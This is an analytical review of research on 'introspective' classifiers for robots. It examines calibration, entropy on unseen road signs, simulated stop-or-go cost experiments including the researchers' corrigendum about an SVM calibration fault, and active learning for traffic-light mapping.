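In 2013 the kernel mattered about as much as averaging did. The squared-exponential SVM, a single-model classifier, did better than the linear GPC, which averages over models, on three of the five signs because it was more uncertain (entropies of 0.31 against 0.25, 0.31 against 0.29 and 0.26 against 0.16). The gap between classifiers with the same kernel was also sometimes small. On one sign the linear SVM reached 0.63 and the linear GPC 0.68, and on another the two squared-exponential classifiers were practically tied at 0.26.

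The linear SVM's results also varied widely between signs. In 2016 it scored 0.66 on one sign, close to the linear GPC's 0.78, but only 0.18 on another, where the linear GPC scored 0.59. An engineer who had tested it only on the first sign would have greatly overestimated it.

### The speed limit sign

Nearly all the classifiers had trouble with one unseen sign, the 70 km/h limit. Grimmett and colleagues think it resembles the training class "lorries prohibited". Both signs are white discs with a red ring and a dark symbol in the middle, so many of the templates that match one will also match the other.

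Averaged over forty runs, six of the seven classifiers had their lowest entropy on the same sign, presumably this one. The GPCs and the IVM averaged between 0.54 and 0.57 on it, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.87 in a wrong label. The random forest averaged 0.39 and the squared-exponential SVM 0.41. The linear SVM was even more confident about a different sign.

This sign is a harder case for a robot than one that looks like nothing in the training set, because a classifier is most likely to mistake a new object for a known one when the two look alike. The GPCs and the IVM were less uncertain about this sign than about any other, but still more uncertain than the SVMs. With the squared-exponential kernel, the GPC's uncertainty exceeded the SVM's by 0.14 on this sign, 0.29 on the sign that drew the most uncertainty, and 0.09 on the sign with the smallest gap.

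### How much of the difference comes from averaging

In 2016 the SVMs averaged about 0.49, the GPCs about 0.72 and LogitBoost 0.02. The difference between the two kinds of single-model classifier, SVMs and LogitBoost, was therefore about twice the difference between the SVMs and the GPCs. Much of LogitBoost's extreme confidence may come from converting its score with a fixed sigmoid, whereas Platt's method fits the SVM's sigmoid to held-out data. LogitBoost's result should therefore not be treated as typical of single-model classifiers.

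The random forest is a more interesting comparison with LogitBoost because both combine 500 decision trees. The forest, which averages separately trained trees, had a mean entropy of 0.69 on the unseen signs. This suggests that some form of averaging helps even without a Gaussian process. But the two methods also differ in how they train their trees and convert the results into probabilities, so averaging isn't the only possible cause.

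The SVMs may also have been at a disadvantage because the two training classes were almost perfectly separable. Platt's method needs mistakes in the held-out data to fit its sigmoid well, as Kuss and Rasmussen's results on the crabs data showed, so a harder pair of signs might have produced a better fit. Grimmett and colleagues note that other pairs of signs produced classifiers with similar precision and recall, but they report entropies only for classifiers trained on "stop" and "lorries prohibited".

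All five classifiers that appear in both years were more uncertain on average in 2016. The smaller training set is a likely reason, since fewer examples leave more models plausible, but the researchers also changed other details, such as how they tuned the SVMs. The level of entropy depends on the experimental setup as well as the classifier, so only comparisons within the same year are safe.

The margins of error in the 2016 results are labelled as standard errors, with values as high as 0.239. The mean of forty numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above about 0.08, so the margins are probably standard deviations between runs. If so, the average differences between GPCs and SVMs are still unlikely to be due to chance, but single training runs vary a great deal, which matters because a robot usually uses one trained classifier rather than the average of forty. For one sign,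 the squared-exponential GPC had a mean uncertainty of 0.58 with a margin of 0.13, and the matching SVM had 0.49 with a margin of 0.11. If the two vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the SVM would be the more uncertain of the two in about three runs out of ten.

Grimmett and colleagues report that all the classifiers were confident on the two familiar signs, but they do not measure how far the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, which determines how well a robot could tell them apart by entropy. This matters for the squared-exponential SVM, whose entropies on one unfamiliar sign in 2013 had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. If its entropies on familiar signs were around 0.05, a cut-off at 0.2 would flag practically every image of the unfamiliar sign. The SVM would then be a good novelty detector despite its low entropy, but its probabilities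 would still be unsuitable for the stop-or-go rule, which uses their actual values.

Rudolph Triebel, one of the four researchers, drew on this line of work in *Approaches for Efficient and Autonomous Learning in Robotics and Computer Vision* (2014) to recommend using the GPC instead of the SVM wherever later processing depends on confidence. In their later correction, Grimmett and colleagues concluded more modestly that the unseen-sign experiment shows the GPCs to be "slightly more introspective" than the SVMs. This conclusion fits the 2013 results and those for the speed limit sign better.

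### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

Strictly, a detector has no unseen class, because anything unfamiliar counts as background. The detection tests therefore measure confidence on new scenes in general, without identifying which patches are unfamiliar.

The 2013 test used only traffic lights, with 500 lights and 500 background patches for training and 1,000 of each for testing. In 2016 Grimmett and colleagues ran three tests, all with small training sets:

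- For traffic lights in Paris, they trained on 250 lights and 500 background patches and tested on 1,000 lights and 2,500 patches.
- For pedestrians, from a collection published by researchers at the carmaker Daimler, they trained on 250 pedestrians and 500 patches and tested on 8,000 pedestrians and 16,000 patches.
- For cars, from the KITTI recordings of a drive through a German city, they trained on 200 cars and 500 patches and tested on 2,000 cars and 5,000 patches.

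The training sets were deliberately small. Dangerous mistakes are rare, and a well-trained detector might make too few in a test of this size to compare, although a robot that operates for years would still make them. The argument is reasonable, but it means the tests show how the classifiers behave with little data, and their ranking might change with more.

Templates suit road signs and traffic lights, which vary little in appearance. Pedestrians and cars vary more, so for these the researchers used histograms of oriented gradients, which record edge directions in each small cell of the image. The table gives precision first and recall second.

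| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVM | 0.995 / 0.916 | 0.953 / 0.872 | 0.868 / 0.725 |
| GPC, squared-exponential | 0.992 / 0.912 | 0.956 / 0.874 | 0.853 / 0.735 |
| GPC, linear | 0.988 / 0.899 | 0.956 / 0.875 | 0.816 / 0.708 |
| SVM, squared-exponential | 0.996 / 0.920 | 0.959 / 0.869 | 0.836 / 0.749 |
| SVM, linear | 0.967 / 0.910 | 0.932 / 0.876 | 0.813 / 0.709 |
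| LogitBoost | 0.978 / 0.908 | 0.961 / 0.794 | 0.826 / 0.681 |
| Random forest | 1.000 / 0.897 | 0.984 / 0.598 | 0.894 / 0.551 |

The GPCs, the IVM and the SVMs performed similarly on all three tasks. LogitBoost and the random forest missed more pedestrians and cars, and the forest missed 40% of the pedestrians. Cars were the hardest for every classifier, probably because they vary so much in appearance and the training set contained only 200 of them.

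The researchers compared confidence by counting how many answers a robot would accept if it deferred whenever the normalised entropy exceeded a threshold. They raised the threshold from 0 to 1 and sorted the accepted answers into correct detections, correct rejections, false alarms and missed objects. At a threshold of 1 the robot accepts everything, so the counts match the precision and recall in the table. At this threshold, the squared-exponential GPC misses about 1,010 pedestrians and raises about 320 false alarms, while the matching SVM misses about 1,050 and raises about 300.

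The classifiers reach these similar totals in different ways. The SVMs and LogitBoost make a considerable number of their mistakes at low entropy, so a robot would accept those mistakes even with a strict threshold. Most of the GPCs' mistakes have high entropy, so the robot would accept them only with a lenient threshold. The GPCs were also less often confidently wrong in the 2013 traffic light test, although they made more mistakes overall. The published precision and recall imply about 113 errors in 2,000 answers for the squared-exponential GPC and 86 for the matching SVM.

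Grimmett and colleagues also measured the share of each classifier's errors that had a predicted probability within a given distance of 0.5. For all three kinds of object, the GPCs, the IVM and the random forest had a larger share of their errors close to 0.5 than the SVMs and LogitBoost. This measure leaves out correct answers, so a classifier that is unsure of everything can score well.

### The price in correct answers

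The GPCs were also less certain about many of their correct answers. At any strict confidence threshold, a robot using a GPC would accept fewer correct detections and correct rejections than one using an SVM. Grimmett and colleagues point out that the answers below the threshold need not become errors, since the robot can gather more data or ask a person. They rank avoiding confident errors above giving confident correct answers. Whether that ranking is right depends on how often the robot can defer.

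The threshold counts are hard to interpret because they can change when only the scale of a classifier's confidences changes. For example, halving all of an SVM's log-odds (the logarithms of the odds that its probabilities express) lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91 and raises the normalised entropy from 0.08 to 0.44. The labels and the ranking of answers by certainty stay the same. But a robot with an entropy threshold of 0.4 would now defer on this answer, and it would accept fewer mistakes and fewer correct answers overall. The same pattern separates the GPCs from the SVMs in the detection tests.

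So it is unclear from the counts whether the GPCs' certainty separates mistakes from correct answers better than the other classifiers' does, or is only lower overall. Comparing the classifiers at the same number of accepted answers would settle this. In the 2016 traffic light test, for example, one could count the errors among the 3,000 most certain of each classifier's 3,500 answers. If the GPC had fewer errors, its ranking would be better, and no correction that preserved the order of the SVM's answers could remove the SVM's extra errors. Neither the 2013 nor the 2016 results include this comparison.

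The caution itself may still be useful. A robot that applies the stop-or-go rule without a separately fitted cut-off depends on the values of the probabilities, so an SVM that needs its log-odds halved is worse for this purpose than a classifier that doesn't. But recalibration would correct the problem with less computation than averaging.

### The random forest's underconfidence

In all three detection tests, the random forest's probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, so its uncertainty was high for correct and incorrect answers alike. This avoids confident errors but leaves a robot with very little to act on. For example, if the probabilities all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, their entropies would all be above 0.88, and a robot that deferred whenever entropy exceeded 0.5 would defer every time.

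Given its accuracy, the forest was badly underconfident. The published precision and recall imply that it was right on about 97% of the traffic light patches, 86% of the pedestrian patches and 85% of the car patches. If it had been calibrated, its confidence would have averaged about 0.97 on the traffic light patches. Underconfidence is as much a calibration error as overconfidence, although it is usually less dangerous for a robot.

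Grimmett and colleagues note that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found a similar tendency in random forests in 2005. Grimmett's group concludes that such a classifier is perhaps introspective, but less useful than one that can also be confident when it is right. They observe the same fault in the GPCs to a much smaller extent.

The forest was confident on the two familiar road signs, so it was not underconfident everywhere. Its trees presumably agree when the classes are easy to separate and split their votes when the task is hard. Underconfidence doesn't necessarily change the ranking, so a correction fitted to held-out data could spread the forest's probabilities out again. The detection tests didn't include such a correction.

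### Entropy and calibration

A classifier gets every sign from an unseen class wrong, whatever its confidence. Higher entropy on these signs can therefore show that one classifier is less overconfident than another, but it isn't evidence that either is well calibrated.

The detection tests could have provided such a check, because they include both correct and incorrect answers. For example, one could take all the pedestrian patches on which a classifier had a confidence near 0.9 and count how many it got right. The 24,000 patches were enough for a good estimate. Grimmett and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose that classifications with an uncertainty of 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten. If the 0.9 is a confidence, this is calibration. If it is a normalised entropy, the confidence is about 0.68, and a calibrated classifier would be wrong about one time in three. They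 do not test the proposal under either reading, and they acknowledge that the GPCs are far from perfectly introspective on any definition.

Even a good result would hold only for the mix of objects and background in the test. The training and test sets both contained roughly two background patches for every object, or somewhat more. A search of a whole street scene covers far more background per object. If a detector calibrated at one object to two background patches gives a patch a 0.5 probability of being an object, the correct probability for the same evidence at one to a hundred would be about 0.02. The researchers reply that cars often use maps or 3D measurements to narrow the search, which brings the mix closer to even. That is a fair defence for cars with such equipment.

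Mean entropy can also be high even when a classifier is very confident about a few unfamiliar objects, and those are the objects that endanger a robot. In 2013 the linear GPC had a mean entropy of 0.68 on one sign, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some images probably had entropies of 0.2 or less, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.97 or more.

The selection of images made the tests easier in some respects. All five unseen classes were road signs, photographed and cropped in the same way as the training images. In the traffic light data, no physical light appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets came from the same drive with the same camera. The researchers also left out yellow lights, partly hidden lights and lights that the data's creators had marked as ambiguous, for example because of motion blur. The creators had recommended these exclusions, which keep the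 labels clean, but blurred and partly hidden lights are among the inputs for which a car most needs accurate confidence estimates.

Small data sets were common in this research well after 2013. Belghazi (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, criticised earlier work for using small data sets in which the test classes differed little or not at all from the training classes. The paper introduced a test-bed on the scale of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, with eight methods of estimating uncertainty for neural networks. The road-sign experiment did use new classes, but only five, with 200 template scores per image and at most 800 training images. Neural networks learn their own features from far more data, and the distance between a new object and the training data depends on those features. The road-sign results therefore can't be carried over to such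 networks without new tests.

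## Simulated stop-or-go decisions and the published correction

The detection tests did not show whether the Gaussian process classifiers' caution would lead a robot to better decisions, so Grimmett and colleagues simulated the decisions and added up their penalties. In 2016 they reported a clear advantage for model averaging, but they later found a fault in the SVMs' probabilities and withdrew that conclusion.

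### The cost experiment

The researchers simulated a robot's decisions using the seven classifiers they had trained to detect traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. For each test patch, the robot applied the stop-or-go rule to the classifier's probability of an object. The researchers fixed the penalty for a needless stop at 1 and raised *K*, the penalty for a missed object, from 1 to 10 million. At each value of *K*, they recorded the number of correct decisions and the total penalty.

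The robot goes only when the predicted probability is below the rule's cut-off, 1/(*K* + 1), which falls from 0.5 at *K* = 1 to about one in ten million at *K* = 10 million. At the largest values of *K*, only a classifier's most extreme probabilities still affect the result. Other fields use the same formula with much smaller cost ratios. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), for example, derives it for medical screening with a cost ratio of 2, which gives a cut-off of one third.

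A robot that always stops provides a baseline for the total cost. It never misses an object, but each background patch adds 1, for a total of 2,500 in the traffic light test, 5,000 in the car test and 16,000 in the pedestrian test. At *K* = 10 million, missing one traffic light adds 4,000 times as much to the total as stopping for every background patch in that test. When *K* is this large, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whether a classifier makes any extremely confident misses.

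### The original result

The first page of the 2016 paper has a chart that counts each classifier's "catastrophic decisions".

| Classifier | Catastrophic decisions |
|---|---|
| SVM, linear | 44 |
| SVM, squared-exponential | 17 |
| LogitBoost | 10 |
| GPC, linear | 0 |
| GPC, squared-exponential | 0 |
| IVM | 0 |
| Random forest | 0 |

All 71 catastrophic decisions came from the three single-model classifiers. In the cost graphs, the SVMs' total costs also rose steeply with *K*. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that model-averaging classifiers "make better decisions" than classifiers such as SVMs and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents, even where their F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) was lower.

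These counts are unlikely to be due to chance. If each of ten independent misses were equally likely to come from LogitBoost or the IVM, all ten would come from LogitBoost about one time in a thousand. But a fault in the experiment can produce a lopsided count as easily as a real difference between the classifiers.

### The gap in the SVM probabilities

The researchers describe such a fault in a corrigendum, which follows the paper in the copy on Oxford's website. The fault was in the calibration step, where Platt's method converts an SVM's scores into probabilities. Because of the bounds they had set for the optimisation, the SVMs never returned a probability between 0.0025 and *ε*, a value below one in a million. Some outputs that belonged in this gap fell below *ε* instead.

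Suppose an SVM should have given an object a probability of 0.001 but gave it 0.0000005. The robot would then stop for the object only if *K* were above about 2 million, instead of 999. At *K* = 100,000, the expected cost of going should be 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, but the robot calculates 0.05. Since stopping has an expected cost of about 1, the robot goes and incurs a cost of 100,000.

The gap also explains the long flat sections in the SVMs' graphs of correct decisions. The cut-off, 1/(*K* + 1), reaches the top of the gap (0.0025) at *K* = 399 and falls to one in a million at *K* = 999,999. No SVM outputs lie between these two cut-offs, so the robot's decisions don't change as *K* rises from 399 to 999,999. It still misses the same objects, even though each miss costs about 2,500 times as much.

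Grimmett and colleagues describe this gap only for the SVMs. Part of the reported advantage of averaging was therefore due to a setting in the calibration software, not to the number of models a classifier keeps.

The fault matters only when *K* is high. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a classifier used at one fixed cost ratio needs accurate calibration only at the corresponding cut-off, because other scores need only fall on the correct side of it. At *K* = 9 the cut-off is 0.1, and the robot goes whether the probability is 0.001 or 0.0000005. The researchers therefore say that their earlier results still stand, including those on unseen road signs. The arithmetic supports this, because a probability of 0.0025 has a normalised entropy of only about 0.025, so moving an output from there to nearly zero hardly affects an average such as the SVMs' 0.49 on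 unseen signs.

### Corrected results

Grimmett and colleagues changed the bounds and repeated the experiment, averaging ten runs for each classifier. The SVMs' number of correct decisions now fell smoothly as *K* rose. Their most confident decisions improved, especially those of the squared-exponential SVM, but some expensive mistakes remained:

- On traffic lights, the linear SVM did better than before but still cost more than every other classifier except LogitBoost.
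- On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than in the original results.
- On cars, the linear SVM made the same bad decisions as before. The additional runs also revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear GPC, which averages over models.

The linear GPC's failure is a problem for the original argument, which attributed good decisions to averaging. The theory makes this failure less surprising. Averaging limits a linear GPC's confidence far from the training data, but that limit can be extremely high.

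The choice of kernel may have affected the results as much as averaging did. Grimmett and colleagues write that each of the "three linear classifiers" made catastrophic decisions on at least one data set, apparently counting LogitBoost as the third. They list the choice of kernel among the factors the experiment didn't control, along with the calibration methods and how they were trained.

The random forest avoided high-cost errors, but only because all its predictions were uncertain. An engineer can get the same protection from any classifier by raising every obstacle probability below 0.001 to 0.001. Once *K* reaches 999, the robot then stops for every patch and so can't make a catastrophic decision. A low total cost at high *K* is therefore weak evidence for averaging unless the classifier also lets the robot go when the path is clear.

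The averages at high *K* are also fragile, because a single image can determine the right-hand end of a curve. At *K* = 10 million, one missed car in one of the ten runs adds a million to the average cost, which is 200 times the cost of stopping for every background patch. The linear GPC had looked safe until the researchers added more runs.

### Two idealised classifiers

The researchers invented two classifiers to compare with the real ones. Both are wrong 25% of the time when the two classes are equally common and the cut-off is 0.5. The "uniform" classifier has the same 25% chance of error at every level of confidence. The "optimal" classifier makes all its mistakes at probabilities around 0.5. The researchers simulated each classifier's outputs for 2,000 objects and 5,000 background patches, the same numbers as in the car test, and repeated this ten times.

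The costs are easy to calculate for simplified versions of the two classifiers. Suppose the uniform classifier spreads 75% of background patches evenly over obstacle probabilities below 0.5 and 25% evenly above, and does the reverse for objects. Suppose the optimal classifier spreads half of the background patches evenly below 0.25, half of the objects evenly above 0.75, and everything else evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. The expected total costs are then as follows.

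| *K* | Uniform | Optimal | Always stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 5,000 |
| 9 | 5,150 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 99 | 5,915 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

At *K* = 1 only the labels matter, so the two classifiers cost the same. At *K* = 9 the cut-off is 0.1. With the uniform classifier, the robot misses 100 objects, at a cost of 900, and stops for 4,250 background patches. Always stopping would cost less. With the optimal classifier, it misses no objects and stops for 4,000 background patches. In the simulation, the optimal classifier also cost no more than the uniform one at any *K*, and its cost levelled off at the number of background patches.

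Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore lead to very different costs. But the researchers chose these classifiers' confidence patterns, so the comparison doesn't show whether real classifiers differ enough to matter.

The optimal classifier could also be improved. In the simple version, every patch with an obstacle probability below 0.25 is clear, yet at *K* = 99 the robot stops for nearly all of them because it stops whenever the probability exceeds 0.01. If engineers recalibrated these outputs to nearly zero, the robot would stop for only 2,500 background patches instead of 4,900. The stop-or-go rule therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as a classifier that makes mistakes only when uncertain.

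Grimmett and colleagues examined how confident the real classifiers were in their mistakes and found that most lay between the two idealised classifiers. The GPCs and the IVM came closest to the optimal classifier, while the linear SVM and LogitBoost were more like the uniform one. The single-model classifiers looked overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier when judged by the share of their mistakes that fell near 0.5.

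That last comparison is unfair to accurate classifiers. The real classifiers were wrong on roughly 2% to 15% of patches, so high confidence was justified more often for them than for a classifier that is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 9,900 answers at a confidence of 0.99 and 100 answers at 0.6. It makes 99 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second, so 71% of its mistakes have a confidence of 0.99. In the simple version of the uniform classifier, only 2% of mistakes have a confidence of 0.99 or more. The calibrated classifier looks far worse on this measure, although its confidence is exactly right. Detecting overconfidence requires measuring the share of confident answers that are wrong, which means counting the correct ones too.

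### The revised conclusion

Grimmett and colleagues still consider the averaging classifiers somewhat more introspective than the single-model ones. But they now conclude that no real classifier in the study consistently avoided catastrophic outcomes on all three data sets, and that the differences in introspection did not consistently affect the robot's decisions. They still call introspection crucial to decision-making, but that claim now rests on the idealised classifiers. They leave for later work both neural networks and the question of whether a classifier can be trained specifically to be more introspective.

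The revised conclusion does not mean that the classifiers are equally good. In discussing the corrected results, the researchers write that the GPC-based classifiers, among which they count the IVM, made poor high-confidence decisions only on the car data. The SVMs also made bad decisions on the other two data sets. The researchers add that the random forest avoided high-cost errors, which appears to conflict with the statement that no classifier did. Averaging may still have an advantage at high *K* on traffic lights and pedestrians, but this experiment is too weak to establish one.

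The correction is evidence for recalibration, because the researchers lowered the SVMs' costs by changing how the calibration step fitted its curve, without averaging over any models. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives a formula for the part of a classifier's excess cost caused by miscalibration, which recalibration can remove. It also gives upper and lower bounds on "grouping loss", the part that arises when a classifier gives the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. An order-preserving correction can't remove grouping loss, but predictive variance could help reduce it. The Oxford experiment reports only the total cost, which combines the two parts.

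The document still has the original abstract and conclusion ahead of the correction, so someone who reads only the abstract will still see the claim that better introspection leads to better decisions.

### How much confidence the test sets could verify

Even with correct software, the test sets were too small to verify the probabilities that matter at high *K*. If a classifier's true error rate is *p*, its chance of making no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An engineer who sees no errors in *n* cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The paper recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing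 has gone wrong yet.

The table shows the results of applying the rule to the three detection tests for a hypothetical classifier that is extremely confident about every patch and makes no errors. The last column gives the *K* at which the cut-off equals the upper bound.

| Test | Patches | Upper bound on the error rate | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 3,500 | 1 in 1,167 | 1,166 |
| Cars | 7,000 | 1 in 2,333 | 2,332 |
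| Pedestrians | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 7,999 |

These bounds are optimistic because only background patches should receive very low obstacle probabilities. The pedestrian test has 16,000 background patches, which weakens its bound to about 1 in 5,300. Yet the experiment continued to *K* = 10 million. Verifying a probability of one in a million takes about three million cases without an error, and the cut-off at *K* = 10 million takes about thirty million. Repeated runs on the same pedestrian collection don't close the gap, because even a classifier that labeled all of its roughly 84,000 images correctly would support a bound of only 1 in 28,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at roughly three billion test runs for software that should fail at most once in a billion runs.

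The cases must also be independent. The traffic light images come from one continuous drive, so the same light can appear in many frames, and a classifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore counts a whole frame or recorded sequence as one case in its method for testing object detection with laser scanners. By that standard, the 3,500 traffic light patches would count as fewer cases, possibly far fewer. The paper also stresses that the rule gives a minimum number of cases, and that any error raises the number required.

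With one error in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a claimed error rate of one in a million would need about 4.7 million cases instead of three million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies the same problem for an assessor with prior beliefs about the software. After a single failure, the assessor needs more failure-free classifications to regain 95% confidence. Under one set of prior beliefs, a single failure reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it.

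It is much easier to show with a small test set that a classifier is overconfident than to confirm that its confidence is justified. If a classifier correctly gives each of 24,000 pedestrian patches an error probability of one in a million, it should make 0.024 errors on average, and the chance of even one error is about 2.4%. The SVMs' confident misses were therefore informative, even though they turned out to be partly caused by the calibration software. A count of zero catastrophic decisions is less informative, because it is compatible with a true average of up to three in a test of the same size.

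Comparing two classifiers' calibration is harder still. *The Verification Tax* (2026) compares language models on five benchmarks. Models that differ measurably in accuracy can be indistinguishable in calibration, and only the largest benchmark, with 14,042 questions, was big enough to compare calibration reliably. Errors are far rarer at the confidence levels in the robot experiment than on those benchmarks.

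The simulation also treated each patch as a separate, final decision. A robot approaching a traffic light sees it in many frames, so it may miss the light in one frame and still stop in time. If errors in different frames were independent, a detector that missed one light in 1,000 per frame would miss the same light in two consecutive frames one time in a million. But a classifier that mistakes an unfamiliar kind of light for background is likely to repeat the mistake in the next frame. The experiment therefore can't show how often a confident error on one patch would lead to a collision.

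## Active learning experiments

In active learning, a classifier selects the examples that a person should label next, usually by uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples with the least certain predictions. Active learning therefore depends on probabilities close to 0.5, whereas stop-or-go decisions depend on probabilities close to zero when mistakes have serious consequences. Uncertainty sampling never selects the examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so the classifier can't learn from them. If model averaging gives more accurate uncertainty estimates, it should also lead to the selection of more useful examples.

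Triebel and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 on maps for self-driving cars. These maps record the positions of traffic lights, lane markings and signs. People usually compile them by hand for each route, which becomes expensive as the number of routes grows. The researchers wanted a classifier to find traffic lights in recorded images and pass only the doubtful cases to a person.

### The algorithm

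The learner uses an informative vector machine (IVM), the faster Gaussian process classifier, and repeats five steps:

1. Train the IVM on all the labelled examples.
2. Classify the next batch of unlabelled images and compute the normalised entropy of each answer.
3. Keep only the images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and sort them from most to least uncertain.
4. Ask a person to label the images at the top of the list, up to a maximum number of questions.
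5. Add the new labels to the training data and start again.

In the main experiments, each batch had 1,000 images, the entropy threshold was 0.97 and the maximum was 50 questions. An entropy above 0.97 corresponds to a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. The images came from the same drive through Paris as those in the detection tests, and the labels supplied with them replaced a person's answers.

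Predictive variance affects which images pass the threshold. With the IVM's formula, Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *v*)), an image qualifies if its mean score *μ* is within about 0.26 of zero when the variance *v* is 0, or within about 0.77 of zero when *v* is 8. The IVM can therefore select an image for labelling some distance from its boundary if the training data provide little information about that image. A support vector machine (SVM) with Platt's sigmoid computes its probability from the score alone, so it selects the images with scores closest to the point where that probability is 0.5.

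### Forgetting

The training set could grow without limit, since nothing guarantees that the learner will stop requesting labels. Triebel and colleagues therefore set a target size. After each round, the algorithm sorts the examples by the entropy reduction the IVM has already calculated for each, and deletes the least informative ones until the set is back to that size.

The rule treats the examples as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is not generally true. In the earlier example, two near-duplicate images had a latent score with a variance of 8 before labelling. Deleting either image raises the entropy by only 0.46 bits, because the other remains. Deleting both raises it by 2.04 bits, more than twice the sum of the separate increases.

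With a cap of 550 examples, the learner performed as well as one with no cap. But this was an easy test. The graph of the uncapped training set's size runs from 550 to only about 650, so the capped learner discarded roughly 100 examples at most. A robot that learned for years would have to discard most of what it had seen. Triebel and colleagues say the result probably depends on the data set and the method needs more extensive tests.

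### The cross-over test

A classifier might choose training images that help only classifiers of its own type. To check for this, the researchers trained an IVM and an SVM on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background patches, then showed both classifiers 1,000 new images, half of them traffic lights. Each classifier chose up to 50 images to add to the training data, which produced an "IVM set" and an "SVM set". The researchers trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each set and tested all four classifiers on another 1,000 images.

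Over 100 repetitions, both types of classifier had better precision and recall when trained on the IVM's choices. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level but small, since the results were all between 0.95 and 1. The significance test treats the repetitions as independent, although they all use data from one drive through one city, so it provides little evidence about other streets.

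The two sets may also have differed in size, because only images above the entropy threshold qualified and Gaussian process classifiers generally give less certain predictions than SVMs. If 50 images qualified with the IVM and only 20 with the SVM, the IVM set would have had 30 more labels, which could improve any classifier trained on it.

An earlier workshop version of the study, *Introspective Active Learning for Scalable Semantic Mapping* by Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, partly answers this objection. It let each classifier choose up to ten images, a limit that both were more likely to reach. The IVM's choices again improved both types of classifier more than the other classifier's did, at a claimed significance level of 99.9%.

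### Eleven rounds of learning

The longer experiment ran for 11 rounds, or epochs, numbered from 0. Both classifiers started with 50 traffic lights and 500 background patches, and each new batch had the same one-to-ten ratio. The researchers measured performance with the F-measure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and averaged it over 100 runs.

The IVM started behind the SVM but overtook it by epoch 2 and stayed ahead. From then on, their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Both classifiers improved faster with images selected by entropy than with random ones. The SVM's uncertainty was therefore also useful for selecting images, even though the Oxford group considers SVMs poor at introspection.

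Triebel and colleagues describe the IVM's advantage as a faster learning rate. But the IVM started lower and so had more room to improve, which may explain part of its faster early rise. Its lasting lead is better evidence of an advantage.

Much of the early gain over random selection may come from finding examples of the rare class, traffic lights. At epoch 0, the IVM's 27 most certain classifications were all of background, mostly plain surfaces such as tarmac, while its 27 least certain were all of traffic lights. Labelling the 27 least certain images would increase the number of traffic lights in the training set from 50 to 77, whereas labelling 27 random images would add two or three. By epoch 3, the IVM also classified traffic lights with high certainty, and its performance had levelled off.

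The number of questions is again a possible confounder. The uncapped IVM's training set grew by only about 100 examples, although the limit of 50 questions per round would have allowed 500, so the threshold rather than the limit must have determined how many questions it asked in most rounds. The SVM's number of questions is not reported. If overconfidence kept most of its images below the threshold, the SVM learned from fewer labels, and an engineer could correct this by lowering the threshold.

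### The active-set fraction

The researchers trained IVMs on 550 examples, with active sets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and tested them on 11,000. The IVMs' confidence grew with the active set up to 60% but changed little beyond that. At 60%, the IVM's behaviour already matched that of the full Gaussian process classifier.

The learning experiments used the 20% setting, with which about 6,000 correct answers and fewer than ten mistakes had an entropy below 0.5. That is a good separation, but 10,000 of the 11,000 images were background, and many of the 6,000 may have been easy patches like the tarmac. The 20% setting was also the least confident of the five, so it would tend to put more images above the question threshold than the full classifier.

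### What explains the advantage

The researchers later found a fault in the SVM's calibration software during their decision experiment, but it is an unlikely explanation. It affected only probabilities below 0.0025, whereas the learners select examples with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 for labelling.

The IVM may have selected more useful images to label because its boundary was better placed, even if it was no better calibrated than the SVM. The images a classifier is least certain about usually lie near its boundary, and if that boundary is close to the ideal one, labels for those images will help any classifier. The IVM's poor start in the 11-round test is some evidence against this explanation, but the IVM and the SVM differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the cause.

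A cleaner test would use the same IVM twice, choosing questions once with its full probability and once with its mean score alone. For example, an image with a mean score of 0.3 and no variance has a probability of 0.62 and an entropy of 0.96, just below the threshold. An image with a mean score of 0.6 and a variance of 8 has a probability of 0.58 and an entropy of 0.98, which exceeds it. Choosing by mean score alone would favour the first image. If including the variance led to faster learning, the improvement would be due to averaging.

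Entropy is also an imperfect guide to how much a label will improve the classifier. An image with a mean latent score of zero and no variance is ambiguous and has the maximum entropy of 1. In the Gaussian approximation, however, labelling it would not reduce uncertainty about the score, because there is none. *JUCAL* (2026) therefore recommends ranking candidates for labelling by epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data can reduce. This problem had little chance to arise in the Paris experiments because the researchers had removed lights marked as ambiguous.

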